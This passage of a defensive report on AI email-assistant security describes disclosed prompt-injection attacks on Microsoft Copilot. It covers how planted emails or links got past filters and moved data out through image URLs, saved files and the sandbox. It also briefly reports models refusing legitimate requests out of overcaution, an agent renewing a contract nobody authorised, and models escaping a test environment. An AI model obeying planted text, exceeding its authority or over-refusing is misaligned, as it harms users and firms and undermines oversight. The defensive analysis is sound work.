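Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote 135 pairs of workplace scenarios for *SudoBench*, which tests whether models make good use of verified information. The scenarios in each pair had the same user request and document, and differed in only one fact, such as whether the company's software had verified the document's author. A model passed a pair only if it correctly acted in one scenario and refused in the other.

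Without verified source labels and a list of permissions, ten models passed 5.8% of pairs on average, purely by chance. With them, the models passed 49%. A hypothetical outside check that blocked every unauthorised action would have raised this to 63%. In the remaining 37%, the models failed to carry out legitimate requests, and the most common stated reason was that the data was sensitive. The researchers ran these tests in April and May 2026, so current models may do better. Even so, the results support leaving the final check to ordinary software. Such a check is harder to build for attacks hidden in documents, because it has to identify which text caused each action.

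Verification can also fail in other ways. The message to Marta came from her supplier's real account, so a check on the sender would have passed it. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) describes a problem with checks that infer what is allowed from the user's request. In long sessions, an assistant may replace the conversation with a summary. If the summary contains an attacker's text, the check may mistake that text for the user's words and allow a payment it would have refused before.

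### Guarantees outside the model

Some controls do not depend on judging claims. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a guarantee for a simplified assistant that fixes its plan before reading any untrusted content. The paper compares this assistant with a hypothetical one that has the same plan and controls but never obeys anything in an email. The assistant counts as secure if planted text cannot make it reveal any private information that the hypothetical one would not also reveal. This definition allows disclosures that the user intended, such as sending a calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting.

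The assistant meets this standard if, by the time it first reads untrusted content, software has permanently withdrawn every tool that an attacker could misuse through planted text. Dongol checked the proof of this by computer. If the software withdraws the tools later, the model can use them in the meantime to leak any information it already holds.

Marta's assistant chose each step as it went, so the proof would not cover it. But the steps for writing a summary are easy to plan in advance, so software could disable the "send" function before the assistant read any mail.

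The proof covers only leaks in which each planted instruction triggers a single tool call, and it assumes an attacker who sees what the assistant sends but not when. It does not cover false summaries or harmful actions that leak nothing. The assistant also can no longer reply to an email it has just read. Dongol points out that a system that blocked every action would also pass the test, so a firm has to check separately that the assistant is still useful.

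No vendor can guarantee today that a model will never obey a planted message, but a vendor may be able to guarantee that such a message cannot cause a particular action, if ordinary software blocks that action whatever the model produces. David C puts these deterministic controls ahead of attempts to keep malicious text away from the model, and warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's trade-off still applies to these controls. For example, a rule that every refund needs a recorded approval will hold up an honest claim if the department head forgot to record the approval.

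## What disclosed attacks on working email assistants show

Controls in ordinary software can have flaws too. Security researchers have looked for such flaws in assistants that companies already use, mostly Microsoft's Copilot products. Between January 2025 and August 2026, they reported several ways to move private data to an outside server. Microsoft has fixed the flaws known as EchoLeak, SearchLeak, CoSnitch and ReLeak, and nobody has reported a victim of any of them.

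### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, found the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version of Copilot. EchoLeak is a zero-click attack, which means it needs no mistake by the victim. The attacker only had to send one email, from any address, and the recipient did not have to open it. The email stayed in the mailbox until the recipient asked Copilot a question and the software retrieved the email as relevant. The researchers wrote the email to cover many office topics so that many questions would retrieve it.

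The stolen data left inside the web address of an image. Copilot put the address in its answer, and the browser requested the image automatically. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes four barriers that failed:

1. A filter screens incoming text for injections. It passed this email, which addressed the human recipient and never mentioned an AI.
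2. Copilot deletes links to outside sites from its answers, but the software did not recognise every way of writing a link.
3. The Copilot web page gives the browser a list of sites that may supply images, called a content security policy. The attacker's server was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and it would fetch material from other servers on request.
4. Copilot normally names the messages behind an answer. An instruction in the email stopped it from naming that one.

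The second and third barriers, both deterministic controls, failed for different reasons. The link remover had a gap in its code. The image list worked as written, but it included a service that would forward requests to anyone.

An attacker could take anything in Copilot's context, including the earlier conversation and any mail, files or chats that Copilot had retrieved. Ravia writes that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented this. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, made the weaker claim to Cybersecurity Dive that the default configuration left most organisations at risk.

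Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. According to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, Microsoft tried a fix in April, found related problems in May and took about five months in all. Gruss thought that was very slow, and explained that Microsoft first had to find the right teams and teach them about a new kind of flaw. Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected.

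### One click on a genuine link

Varonis, another security company, found three attacks on Copilot that needed one click: Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch. In each, the attacker writes instructions into a link to Copilot's website and sends the link by email or chat. When the victim clicks, Copilot treats the instructions as if the victim had typed them, so training a model to give outside text less influence would probably not help.

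Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes the attack on the business version of Copilot. Link filters were unlikely to stop it because the link led to a real Microsoft address. A second safeguard turned web code in Copilot's answer into harmless text, but only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so by then it had already requested the attacker's image. The browser could load images only from permitted sites, but these included Bing, whose image search then fetched the attacker's address. The attacker could obtain emails, calendar entries and company files, including still-valid security codes for other accounts.

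Varonis published its account on 15 June 2026, after the repair. It did not say when it reported the flaw to Microsoft, so the time from report to repair is unknown.

Published severity scores for SearchLeak also conflict. Microsoft called the flaw critical on its own scale but scored it 6.5 out of 10, or medium, on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reported a score of 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. That score was based on the assumption that the attack needed no action by the user, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026). But The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* disputes the 7.5 and reports that Microsoft and the database both gave 6.5. The database may have corrected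 its entry since.

The need for a click justifies a lower score, but it does little to protect a large firm. If an attacker sends the link to 200 employees and each has a 3% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.97^200, or 99.8%.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) covers one of the two attacks on the consumer version, Copilot Personal. The attack could reach a Gmail account because users can connect Gmail, Google Drive and other services to Copilot. A setting in the attack's link made Copilot run the attacker's request without waiting for the user to press Enter. Varonis found the setting by repeatedly asking Copilot why such an attack would fail. Copilot leaked the data by fetching a web page whose address contained it. In one test, Copilot retrieved the full text of an email containing a password.

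Varonis also found that a web page could plant instructions in Copilot's memory if the user asked Copilot to summarize the page. Those instructions stayed active, even after a password change, until the user deleted them by hand. Anyone cleaning up after such an attack therefore has to inspect the assistant's memory as well as reset passwords.

Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft released the fixes on 18 August 2026, about eight months later. Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone exploited CoSnitch.

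### ReLeak

Cato Networks bought Aim in September 2025, and the team that found EchoLeak is now Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026 the team published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Simonovich (2026) presents in *ReLeak* as a sequel to EchoLeak. Like EchoLeak, each attack began with an email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question. Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that Microsoft's injection filter blocked none of them. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, the planted instructions looked like legitimate requests.

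The attacks differed in how the data got out:

- Copilot put the data in the address of an image, and Bing passed it to the attacker's server.
- Copilot saved a document containing a link with the data in it. Microsoft's servers later processed the file and followed the link.
- Copilot ran a program that sent the data out directly. Such programs run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have no network connection.

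*Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in tests of the second route, the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document. A user who read all of Copilot's answer and then closed the window would still have lost the data. The third route contradicted Microsoft's documentation, which rules out network traffic to or from the sandbox. The severity score for that flaw rose from 7.4 to 8.6.

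Antipov adds that the researchers used AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. Before finding EchoLeak, Aim had spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned. If agents greatly reduce the work such searches take, both researchers and criminals will find more flaws.

Another team had already broken out of Copilot's sandbox that summer. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes an attack in which a malicious document gave an outsider a live connection to the victim's chat. The outsider could send requests, read the replies and decide what to ask next, so they did not need to know in advance which files were worth stealing.

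### Repair times and the next way out

The table gives the repair times, including the time for Reprompt, which also affected Copilot Personal. The times for ReLeak are ranges because Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026, and the published accounts do not date each report separately.

| Flaw | Version of Copilot | Reported | Repaired | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
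| EchoLeak | Business | January 2025 | About May 2025 | About 5 months |
| Reprompt | Consumer | August 2025 | January 2026 | About 5 months |
| CoSnitch | Consumer | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | About 8 months |
| SearchLeak | Business | Unknown | By 15 June 2026 | Unknown |
| ReLeak, code | Business | July–August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 4–7 weeks |
| ReLeak, files | Business | July–August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 12–15 weeks |
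| ReLeak, images | Business | July–August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 12–16 weeks |

For more than a third of the time from January 2025 to mid-November 2026, Microsoft therefore knew of at least one unrepaired flaw in the business version that its customers did not know about. Microsoft made the repairs on its own servers and told customers in its CoSnitch notice that they need take no action. This saves customers work, but it also means that a firm cannot shorten its exposure by patching promptly.

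Fixing one image route can leave a similar one open. EchoLeak sent its image request through Teams, and SearchLeak sent one through Bing. Within ten weeks of SearchLeak's publication, Cato reported another attack that used Bing and, unlike SearchLeak, required no click.

Large software products normally need repeated repairs. Firms still use browsers, which need them constantly, so the number of flaws in Copilot is weak evidence that it is unusually unsafe. The greater concern is that EchoLeak and all three ReLeak attacks began with Copilot acting on a stranger's text. Microsoft's repairs blocked particular ways for data to leak but did not remove that weakness, and new features such as saving files and running code created more ways for data to leak. Cato concludes that "too little progress has been made", although the faster repair of the code flaw suggests that Microsoft has become better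 at responding.

### Summaries that mislead

An attacker who wants to deceive the reader doesn't need a way to get data out. *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the security company Permiso used text in an email to alter Copilot's summary of it. In one test, Copilot produced a normal summary and then added a false security alert telling the user to verify an account. The attacker only had to send the email and wait for the recipient to request a summary.

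Permiso tested three places where Copilot summarises mail. The Summarize button in Outlook sometimes detected the planted instructions and stopped, but longer and more realistic emails gave less predictable results. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to repeat the attacker's text. A firm that tests only the Outlook button could therefore overestimate its protection.

Andi Ahmeti, a Permiso researcher, argues that people who have learned to distrust suspicious emails do not extend that distrust to AI summaries. This is plausible, but the tests examined what Copilot wrote and did not measure how many readers would believe it.

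### Attempts by criminals

In March 2026, Permiso's researchers stressed that their findings did not indicate widespread attacks. By October, another security company, Barracuda, had found phishing emails that carried hidden text for AI assistants. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes one that looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters. It had a password-protected attachment for the human reader. If the reader ignored the message, the hidden text could make an assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent.

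Barracuda also described an invoice email with a hidden instruction to add a false priority task to the summary. The task was to change the supplier's payment details. A buyer like Marta might see it in her morning digest without opening the invoice.

These emails are evidence that criminals have started trying such attacks. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino's report mentions no assistant that obeyed the hidden text or firm that lost money. Barracuda could count only the attacks it recognised, and an email worded like EchoLeak's, as ordinary instructions to a colleague, would be much harder to spot.

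### Why the lack of known victims proves little

Victims would have had trouble noticing any of the data thefts. In EchoLeak, Copilot did not name the malicious email. Varonis says the outgoing request in CoSnitch looked like any other request Copilot makes to fetch a page. In the image and file versions of ReLeak, Microsoft's servers made the final connection to the attacker, so a firm monitoring only its own network would not have seen it.

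Suppose a firm starts with a 20% estimate that someone exploited a particular flaw before its repair, and believes that such a theft would come to light one time in ten. After hearing of no victims, it should lower its estimate only to

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18%.

If nine in ten thefts came to light, the same lack of reports would lower the estimate to about 2%. Microsoft can examine its own servers, so its statement about EchoLeak is stronger evidence than a lack of reports from customers. But in the statement Goldman quotes, Microsoft does not explain how it checked.

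Some accounts instead make researchers' demonstrations sound like real attacks. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), a partly AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the attack as "directly causing harm", although Varonis had only demonstrated it. Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) has a headline about a "campaign" and "victims", but the hackers were Cato's researchers. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025) calls the exploit it describes "real-world" because the exploit worked on a product in commercial use.

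The companies that found these flaws also sell protection against them. Ravia's article ends by recommending Aim's own product, and both Varonis articles offer a sales demonstration. The companies therefore have a reason to publish dramatic successes and leave out failed attempts, so nobody can calculate an attack success rate from their reports. The flaws themselves are not in doubt, since Microsoft acknowledged and repaired them.

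Researchers also choose which products to attack, and Aim picked Copilot because it was among the most widely used assistants. The detailed cases here therefore do not show that Copilot is weaker than its rivals. Willison (2025) considered EchoLeak a variant of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products". Underhill notes that researchers have demonstrated prompt injection in Google Workspace's AI tools, and OpenAI has acknowledged an email attack that worked on ChatGPT. Varonis has also made Atlassian's assistant leak data with one click.

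Published cases also leave out flaws that only criminals have found. Researchers usually report a flaw and wait for it to be fixed before publishing, but criminals have a strong incentive to keep a working attack secret.

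## When the remaining risk is too high to accept

A firm has to decide whether to use an assistant without knowing how many undiscovered flaws it has. David C advises against using a language model where a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He suggests estimating the damage by assuming the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the assistant's tools. He does not say how to tell when a risk is intolerable.

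If we assume that an attacker controls the assistant, the risk estimate no longer depends on how likely an attack is to work. An attacker who controlled an assistant that can take actions could read every file the user can open and send email in the user's name. This assumption exaggerates most attacks, because someone who sends one email and waits has less control than someone at the user's keyboard. But the ChatMate attack on Copilot came close to that level of control by giving an outsider a live connection to the victim's chat.

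David C also passes on a design rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Marta would not let a supplier search her files, so an assistant that has just read the supplier's email should not be able to search them either.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

As a rule of thumb, a firm can check whether an assistant combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and argues that the only safe course is to avoid combining all three. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because a determined attacker will look for the other 5%.

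Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an AI agent should have no more than two of these properties in any session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state (for example, by altering records) or communicate externally.

Meta says an agent should not act on its own if a task needs all three properties in one session (before the model restarts with an empty context). A person must approve the agent's actions, or the firm must have another reliable way to check them.

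The trifecta covers only theft, while Meta's rule also covers sabotage. For example, an assistant that reads outside email and can delete a factory's production schedule, but cannot send anything out, has all three of Meta's properties even though it lacks one part of the trifecta.

Willison welcomed the broader rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers every sensitive system, so an agent without access to those systems can change only things that don't matter to its user's security. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but a firm using such an agent must still decide which systems are sensitive.

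An assistant that reads a mailbox has the first two properties from the start. Meta discusses an imaginary Email-Bot and gives three ways to make it comply:

- It reads only mail from trusted senders. The message to Marta would have passed this test.
- It has no access to sensitive data, as in a test environment. This excludes almost any working mailbox.
- It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft.

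Of the three parts of the trifecta, most firms can practically restrict only outside communication. Willison also considers it the easiest to restrict without making an assistant much less useful.

Neither rule depends on how bad the result would be, so a mailbox full of newsletters and one that names police informants would get the same answer. Meta also says its rule does not cover what it considers lesser consequences, such as false information in an agent's response. But false information could be the worst consequence for the on-call engineer who reads only the digest.

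### Six questions

A firm can fill these gaps by asking six questions about each proposed use:

1. Can outsiders put text in front of the model?
2. What is the worst result if they take control of it?
3. Can the firm reverse that result?
4. Would the firm notice in time?
5. Does a law or duty forbid the risk, or would people who never agreed to it bear the harm?
6. Does a control outside the model limit the loss?

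This list combines the points above with advice from three guides: OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), and the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The Australian centre wrote its guide with five partner agencies from the United States, the UK, Canada and New Zealand.

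An assistant connected to a mailbox almost always reads text written by outsiders. IMDA contrasts an agent that can search the web with one that reads only an internal knowledge base maintained by trusted staff. The second agent is much harder for an attacker to reach, but only until someone pastes a customer's email into the knowledge base.

To judge the worst result, the firm should consider everything the assistant can reach, whatever task it is meant to do. OpenAI describes an invoice-processing agent that finds a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that the agent can keep working. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to commit the company to a contract. The agent makes this mistake unprompted, and an attacker could also suggest such a renewal in an email.

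IMDA notes that a firm can easily reschedule a meeting but can't easily undo a contract or an email to an outside party. OpenAI adds that a firm can't always undo a disclosure, even though reading data may change nothing in a system. Whether it can depends on what leaked, since a firm can replace a stolen password but can't make a competitor forget a price list.

OpenAI recommends asking which outcomes would be hard to detect afterwards. This report also asks whether the firm would notice them in time, because noticing helps most while the firm can still act. If a system keeps deleted files for 30 days and staff check only once a quarter, they may discover a deletion too late to recover the file. Logs may not help either. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an attacker who uses a procurement agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because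 they show a trusted agent doing its job. David C suggests watching for failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several tries, but attackers who have practised on another copy of the assistant may not cause any.

OpenAI's guide covers regulated outcomes, and this report adds a concern for people who never agreed to the risk. A firm that risks its own money can decide whether the time saved is worth the risk. A client or patient whose details are in an email gains little from the assistant and may not know it exists. The firm can sometimes ask for their consent. If it can't, it should require much stronger evidence that the assistant is safe before exposing them to the risk.

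OpenAI uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most serious thing an agent can do before it needs another independent decision. A spending cap in the payment system, outside the model, limits this effect, but an instruction to the model does not. IMDA warns that the model may "forget" an instruction or an attacker may bypass it.

A control also limits loss only on the routes it covers. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison describes a gap in the tool that Anthropic's Claude uses to fetch web pages. The tool was meant to open only addresses the user had typed or a search had returned, so that an attacker could not make Claude put stolen data into a new address. But Ayush Paul found that it would also follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site with a link for each letter, and Claude spelled out its user's name, home city and employer by following them.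 Anthropic has since closed the gap.

### Three verdicts

The answers lead to one of three verdicts, which are also a synthesis:

- **Suitable:** Outsiders cannot reach the model, or the worst they could do is minor, or the firm would notice the damage in time to reverse it. No law or duty forbids the risk, and nobody else would suffer serious harm.
- **Suitable with named restrictions:** The assistant would otherwise be unsuitable, but specific controls outside the model reduce the worst result to an acceptable level. The verdict lists these controls and no longer holds if someone turns one off.
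- **Unsuitable:** A law or duty forbids the risk, or an attack could cause severe harm that the firm could not reverse in time, and no outside control prevents it.

The way Marta's firm had set up her assistant made it unsuitable. A stranger could use it to steal any document she could open, the firm could not undo the theft, and nothing in her summary would reveal it. If software disabled file search, web access and sending whenever the assistant summarised her mail, the worst result would be a false summary. She could accept that risk for routine delivery dates and check the original message if a date looked odd, so the assistant would be suitable for that task.

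Some vendors offer restrictions of this kind. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode limits the network requests that could carry data out of ChatGPT. Willison thinks it looks very good because the limits are deterministic and do not depend on a model's judgement. OpenAI warns that a planted message can still affect a response's accuracy. Lockdown Mode could therefore help justify using an assistant where data theft is the main danger, but it would do little for someone who relies on accurate summaries.

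The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners are stricter, advising organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Until standards mature, they also advise putting resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. Read literally, this advice would keep assistants that can take actions out of nearly every business mailbox, because nearly all contain something sensitive. The verdict with named restrictions is more permissive, since it allows an assistant access to sensitive data if an outside control prevents the serious harm.

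That permission is of little use to a firm that cannot check whether its controls work. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the UK's NCSC, one of the partner agencies, says that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions. A small firm without security staff would do better to follow the stricter advice.

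### Twenty campaigns a year

Suppose attackers run 20 campaigns a year against an assistant, and each has a 2% chance of success. That is about the rate at which Claude Opus 5 failed within 15 attempts in Anthropic's test, although a particular firm's rate could be very different. If the campaigns are independent, the chance of at least one breach in a year is

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%.

Over five years it is 87%.

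The campaigns may not be independent. At the other extreme, one firm in fifty might have a weakness that every campaign exploits, while the other 49 are immune. A firm that didn't know whether it had the weakness would then face only a 2% chance of a breach each year. The average would still be 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 breaches per firm per year, because the vulnerable firm would suffer 20.

Two organisations might face these same odds. The first is a distributor whose assistant can cancel orders. Staff would notice false cancellations the same day and could reinstate the orders, but overtime and late deliveries would cost a total of $50,000. The second is a police unit whose mailbox contains the name of an informant inside a criminal gang. Each assistant saves $150,000 a year in staff time.

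**Expected loss**, the earlier estimate of residual risk, is attempts times success rate times cost. For the distributor, this is 0.4 breaches a year × $50,000 per breach, or $20,000 a year. Even two breaches in a year would cost less than the assistant saves. The distributor can reasonably accept the risk, although a cheap limit on how many orders the assistant may cancel would still be worthwhile.

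For the police unit, the same method requires putting a dollar value on the harm of exposing the informant, who might be killed. With a 33% yearly chance of exposure, the assistant would be worth using only if that value were below about $450,000, a figure few people would accept. But if a vendor reported an attack success rate of 0.01% per campaign, the yearly chance would fall to 0.2% and the break-even value would rise to $75 million. Governments usually assign far less than that to preventing a death, so by this method the assistant would now be worth using.

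However, the police unit could not verify the 0.01%. By the rule of three, it would need about 30,000 independent failed attempts by attackers as capable as the gang's, and a new version of the model could make the result out of date. Expected loss works well for harms that an organisation can absorb and measure, but it is much less reliable when the decision depends on a tiny probability that nobody has measured well.

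**Worst-case reasoning** avoids this problem by assuming that the attack succeeds. The police unit should then keep the assistant away from the informant's name, whatever the vendor's test results. Applied without limits, though, the method would also rule out email, since a thief could steal an officer's password. It works best for judging the worst result that the outside controls still allow.

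**"As low as reasonably practicable"** (ALARP) is a standard from British health and safety law. *ALARP "at a glance"*, from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), quotes a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. Employers must weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

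Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, a firm would reject a $30,000 precaution that prevented $20,000 of expected harm. Under ALARP, it might have to adopt the precaution, because it can refuse only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* notes that HSE's guidelines do not define "gross", so the standard leaves room for dispute. Precautions also cannot justify every risk. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* refers to an earlier framework with three regions of risk, one of them unacceptable.

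ALARP is a legal standard for health and safety, so applying it to stolen data is often only an analogy. It fits the police unit quite well because a person's life is at stake. If keeping the assistant out of the informant's files cost $10,000 a year in lost time, that would be a small price for removing a one-in-three chance of exposure. HSE notes that the only way to eliminate a risk entirely is to stop the activity. That would put a mine owner out of business, but the police can stop using the assistant for one set of files and have officers read them instead.

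Worst-case reasoning should come first when the harm would be irreversible or would fall on people who never agreed to it. Expected loss can settle most other cases. Once a use has passed these tests, ALARP gives a reason to keep adding restrictions until the next one would be far too burdensome for the protection it offers.

### People are fooled by email too

One objection to this test is that it holds assistants to a higher standard than people. Employees open malicious attachments and believe false invoices, and firms still let them read email.

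Anthropic has published evidence that people can be very poor at spotting danger. In a study that Willison describes, 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the routine permission requests. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic says Claude Code's auto mode, which checks actions without asking the user, would have blocked 89% of these commands.

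Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against prompt injection, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. By the rule of three, the true success rate in such tests is below about 0.4%, or about 4% if only the 72 separate scenarios count as independent. Willison found the results encouraging but wanted more independent confirmation. Both tests involved programming, so neither shows how often an office worker or an email assistant would be tricked by a message.

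Zero risk is the wrong standard. A firm would be safer if it replaced a clerk with an assistant that was harder to fool and had no more power. But an assistant often works alongside a person, which gives attackers a second target. Suppose a message has a 3% chance of fooling Marta and, independently, a 2% chance of fooling her assistant. The chance that it fools at least one of them is 1 − 0.97 × 0.98, or about 4.9%. Adding the assistant lowers the risk only if it also protects Marta, for instance by catching messages that would have fooled her.

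Assistants also fail differently from people. Attackers can rehearse on their own copy of an assistant, but if they rehearse on Marta, she may report them. An assistant can also search years of email in the time she takes to read one message. Willison adds that people face consequences if they abuse someone's trust, and an AI system cannot be held accountable in that way.

Firms require a second signature for their most serious decisions, or limit what each person can approve, so that they don't rely on one employee's judgement. The Claude Code study suggests that routine human approval is weaker than many firms assume, so they need better controls on both people and assistants. In OpenAI's example of the lapsed subscription, an employee recognises that renewal is a new commitment and refers it to someone else, conventional software stops because renewal is outside its rules, and the agent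 may try to pay.

### The cost of refusing

When a firm bans assistants, staff lose the time they would have saved, and some may look for a way around the ban. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push people towards "less governed alternatives". OpenAI sells agents, so this argument is in its interest, but the danger is real. If a firm of 200 people bans assistants and one in ten connects a personal one to their work email, the firm has 20 assistants that it did not configure and cannot monitor.

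A firm should count these drawbacks when it compares a ban with a restricted assistant. The restricted assistant may be the safer choice if it would leave less risk than the tools staff would otherwise use in secret. But if a law or duty forbids its use, the firm has to block personal assistants from the sensitive data regardless of this comparison, and give staff another way to get their work done.

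A refusal also does not have to cover the whole organisation. The police unit can keep assistants out of its informant files and still use one for room bookings. The NCSC expects significant benefits from AI agents for tasks that are repetitive, well understood and low risk.

A firm that rejects a particular design may still be able to keep much of its benefit. In August 2026, after several incidents involving AI agents, the NCSC advised organisations to start by assessing how much autonomy a system needs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. If most of the time saved comes from drafting replies, a firm can let the assistant write drafts and have its staff send them.

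## Keeping untrusted email apart from sensitive data

Even an assistant that only writes drafts can have both a stranger's message and the firm's contracts in its context. An instruction planted in the message could then leak a contract through an image address before anyone reads the draft. Compartmentalisation means separating untrusted content, sensitive data and powerful tools so that no model process has access to all three. A model process is one run of a model with its own context and tools, so two processes can be separate even if they use the same model.

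### Dropping to the sender's privileges

David C recommends that a model hold only the privileges of the person whose text it is processing. Under this rule, if a thread contains messages from a colleague and a supplier, the assistant should be limited to what the supplier is allowed to do.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, connect this idea to Biba's integrity model of 1977, which has two rules:

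1. A program that reads data less trustworthy than itself drops to the level of that data.
2. A program may not change anything above its own level.

A program can regain its level only through approval from a trusted source.

Biba's rules protect data from improper changes, but they are not enough to keep it secret. If Marta's assistant opens a contract and then reads the supplier's email, revoking its file access leaves the contract in its context. The software has to start a fresh process for the email, or block every channel the assistant could use to send data out before it reads the email. Dongol's proof depends on the same order of events.

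If followed strictly, the principle blocks some ordinary requests. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of asking an assistant to read an email and add any meeting request to the calendar. A stranger can't write to Marta's calendar, so an assistant that has read the stranger's email shouldn't either. But a stranger can send her an invitation to accept or ignore, so the assistant could send one instead. Many other tasks have no such substitute, and Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem for defences of this kind.

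### Five forms of separation

From weakest to strongest, a firm can use:

1. **Sensitivity labels.** Someone marks a file or message as confidential, and the assistant's software keeps it out of the context.
2. **Exclusion of external mail.** The software ignores messages from outside senders when it gathers material for an answer.
3. **A separate mailbox and account.** The assistant signs in as its own user, for instance to an address for delivery notices. That user has no permission to open contracts, so the file store would have refused the request that it granted to Marta's assistant.
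4. **A separate tenant or network.** A tenant is one organisation's partition of a cloud service, with its own accounts and settings. Separate networks also remove the direct route between the two sets of data.
5. **No connection.** No assistant can read the mailbox.

Labels and the external-mail rule are filters inside a product that already has permission to read everything, so a single fault can expose the data. A separate account relies instead on the access checks that apply to every user. The order assumes competent configuration, since a separate tenant is of little use if someone shares the sensitive folder with it. A separate network is only as secure as its remaining connections to the outside. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) cites an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment through a flaw in its only permitted way out.

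### The confidential emails that Copilot summarised

In early 2026, sensitivity labels failed without any attacker. Microsoft lets administrators write a data loss prevention policy that stops Copilot from using items with chosen labels. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers reported on 21 January that Copilot Chat was using labelled emails despite such policies. In an advisory on 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. A fix was reaching customers by 10 February, 20 days after the first report. It is unclear how long the fault had existed before it was reported.

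Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* describes Copilot as reading the emails "without proper authorization", but Copilot still had only the user's own permissions. The fault therefore showed people messages they could already open and did not expose employees' mail to each other. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that the threads in the affected folders presumably included incoming mail.

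The fault alone therefore did limited harm. It mattered more combined with prompt injection, because an attack like EchoLeak could have reached labelled mail that the firm believed was off limits.

After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros sent a labelled message about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot said it had found a reference but could not disclose it. Any firm can easily repeat this test by putting such a message in every folder and asking about it after each update.

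Labels have gaps even when the software works. As of April 2026, Microsoft's protection covered only emails sent since the start of 2025. It did not cover calendar invitations or check files that users uploaded into a prompt. Copilot could still cite labelled items in its answers, revealing that they existed. Policy changes could take four hours to take effect.

### Outside mail that looks internal

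In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a rule that stops Copilot from using email from external senders. The rule is off by default and has been in preview since June. Microsoft (2026) planned general release for July 2026 but has since postponed it to June 2027.

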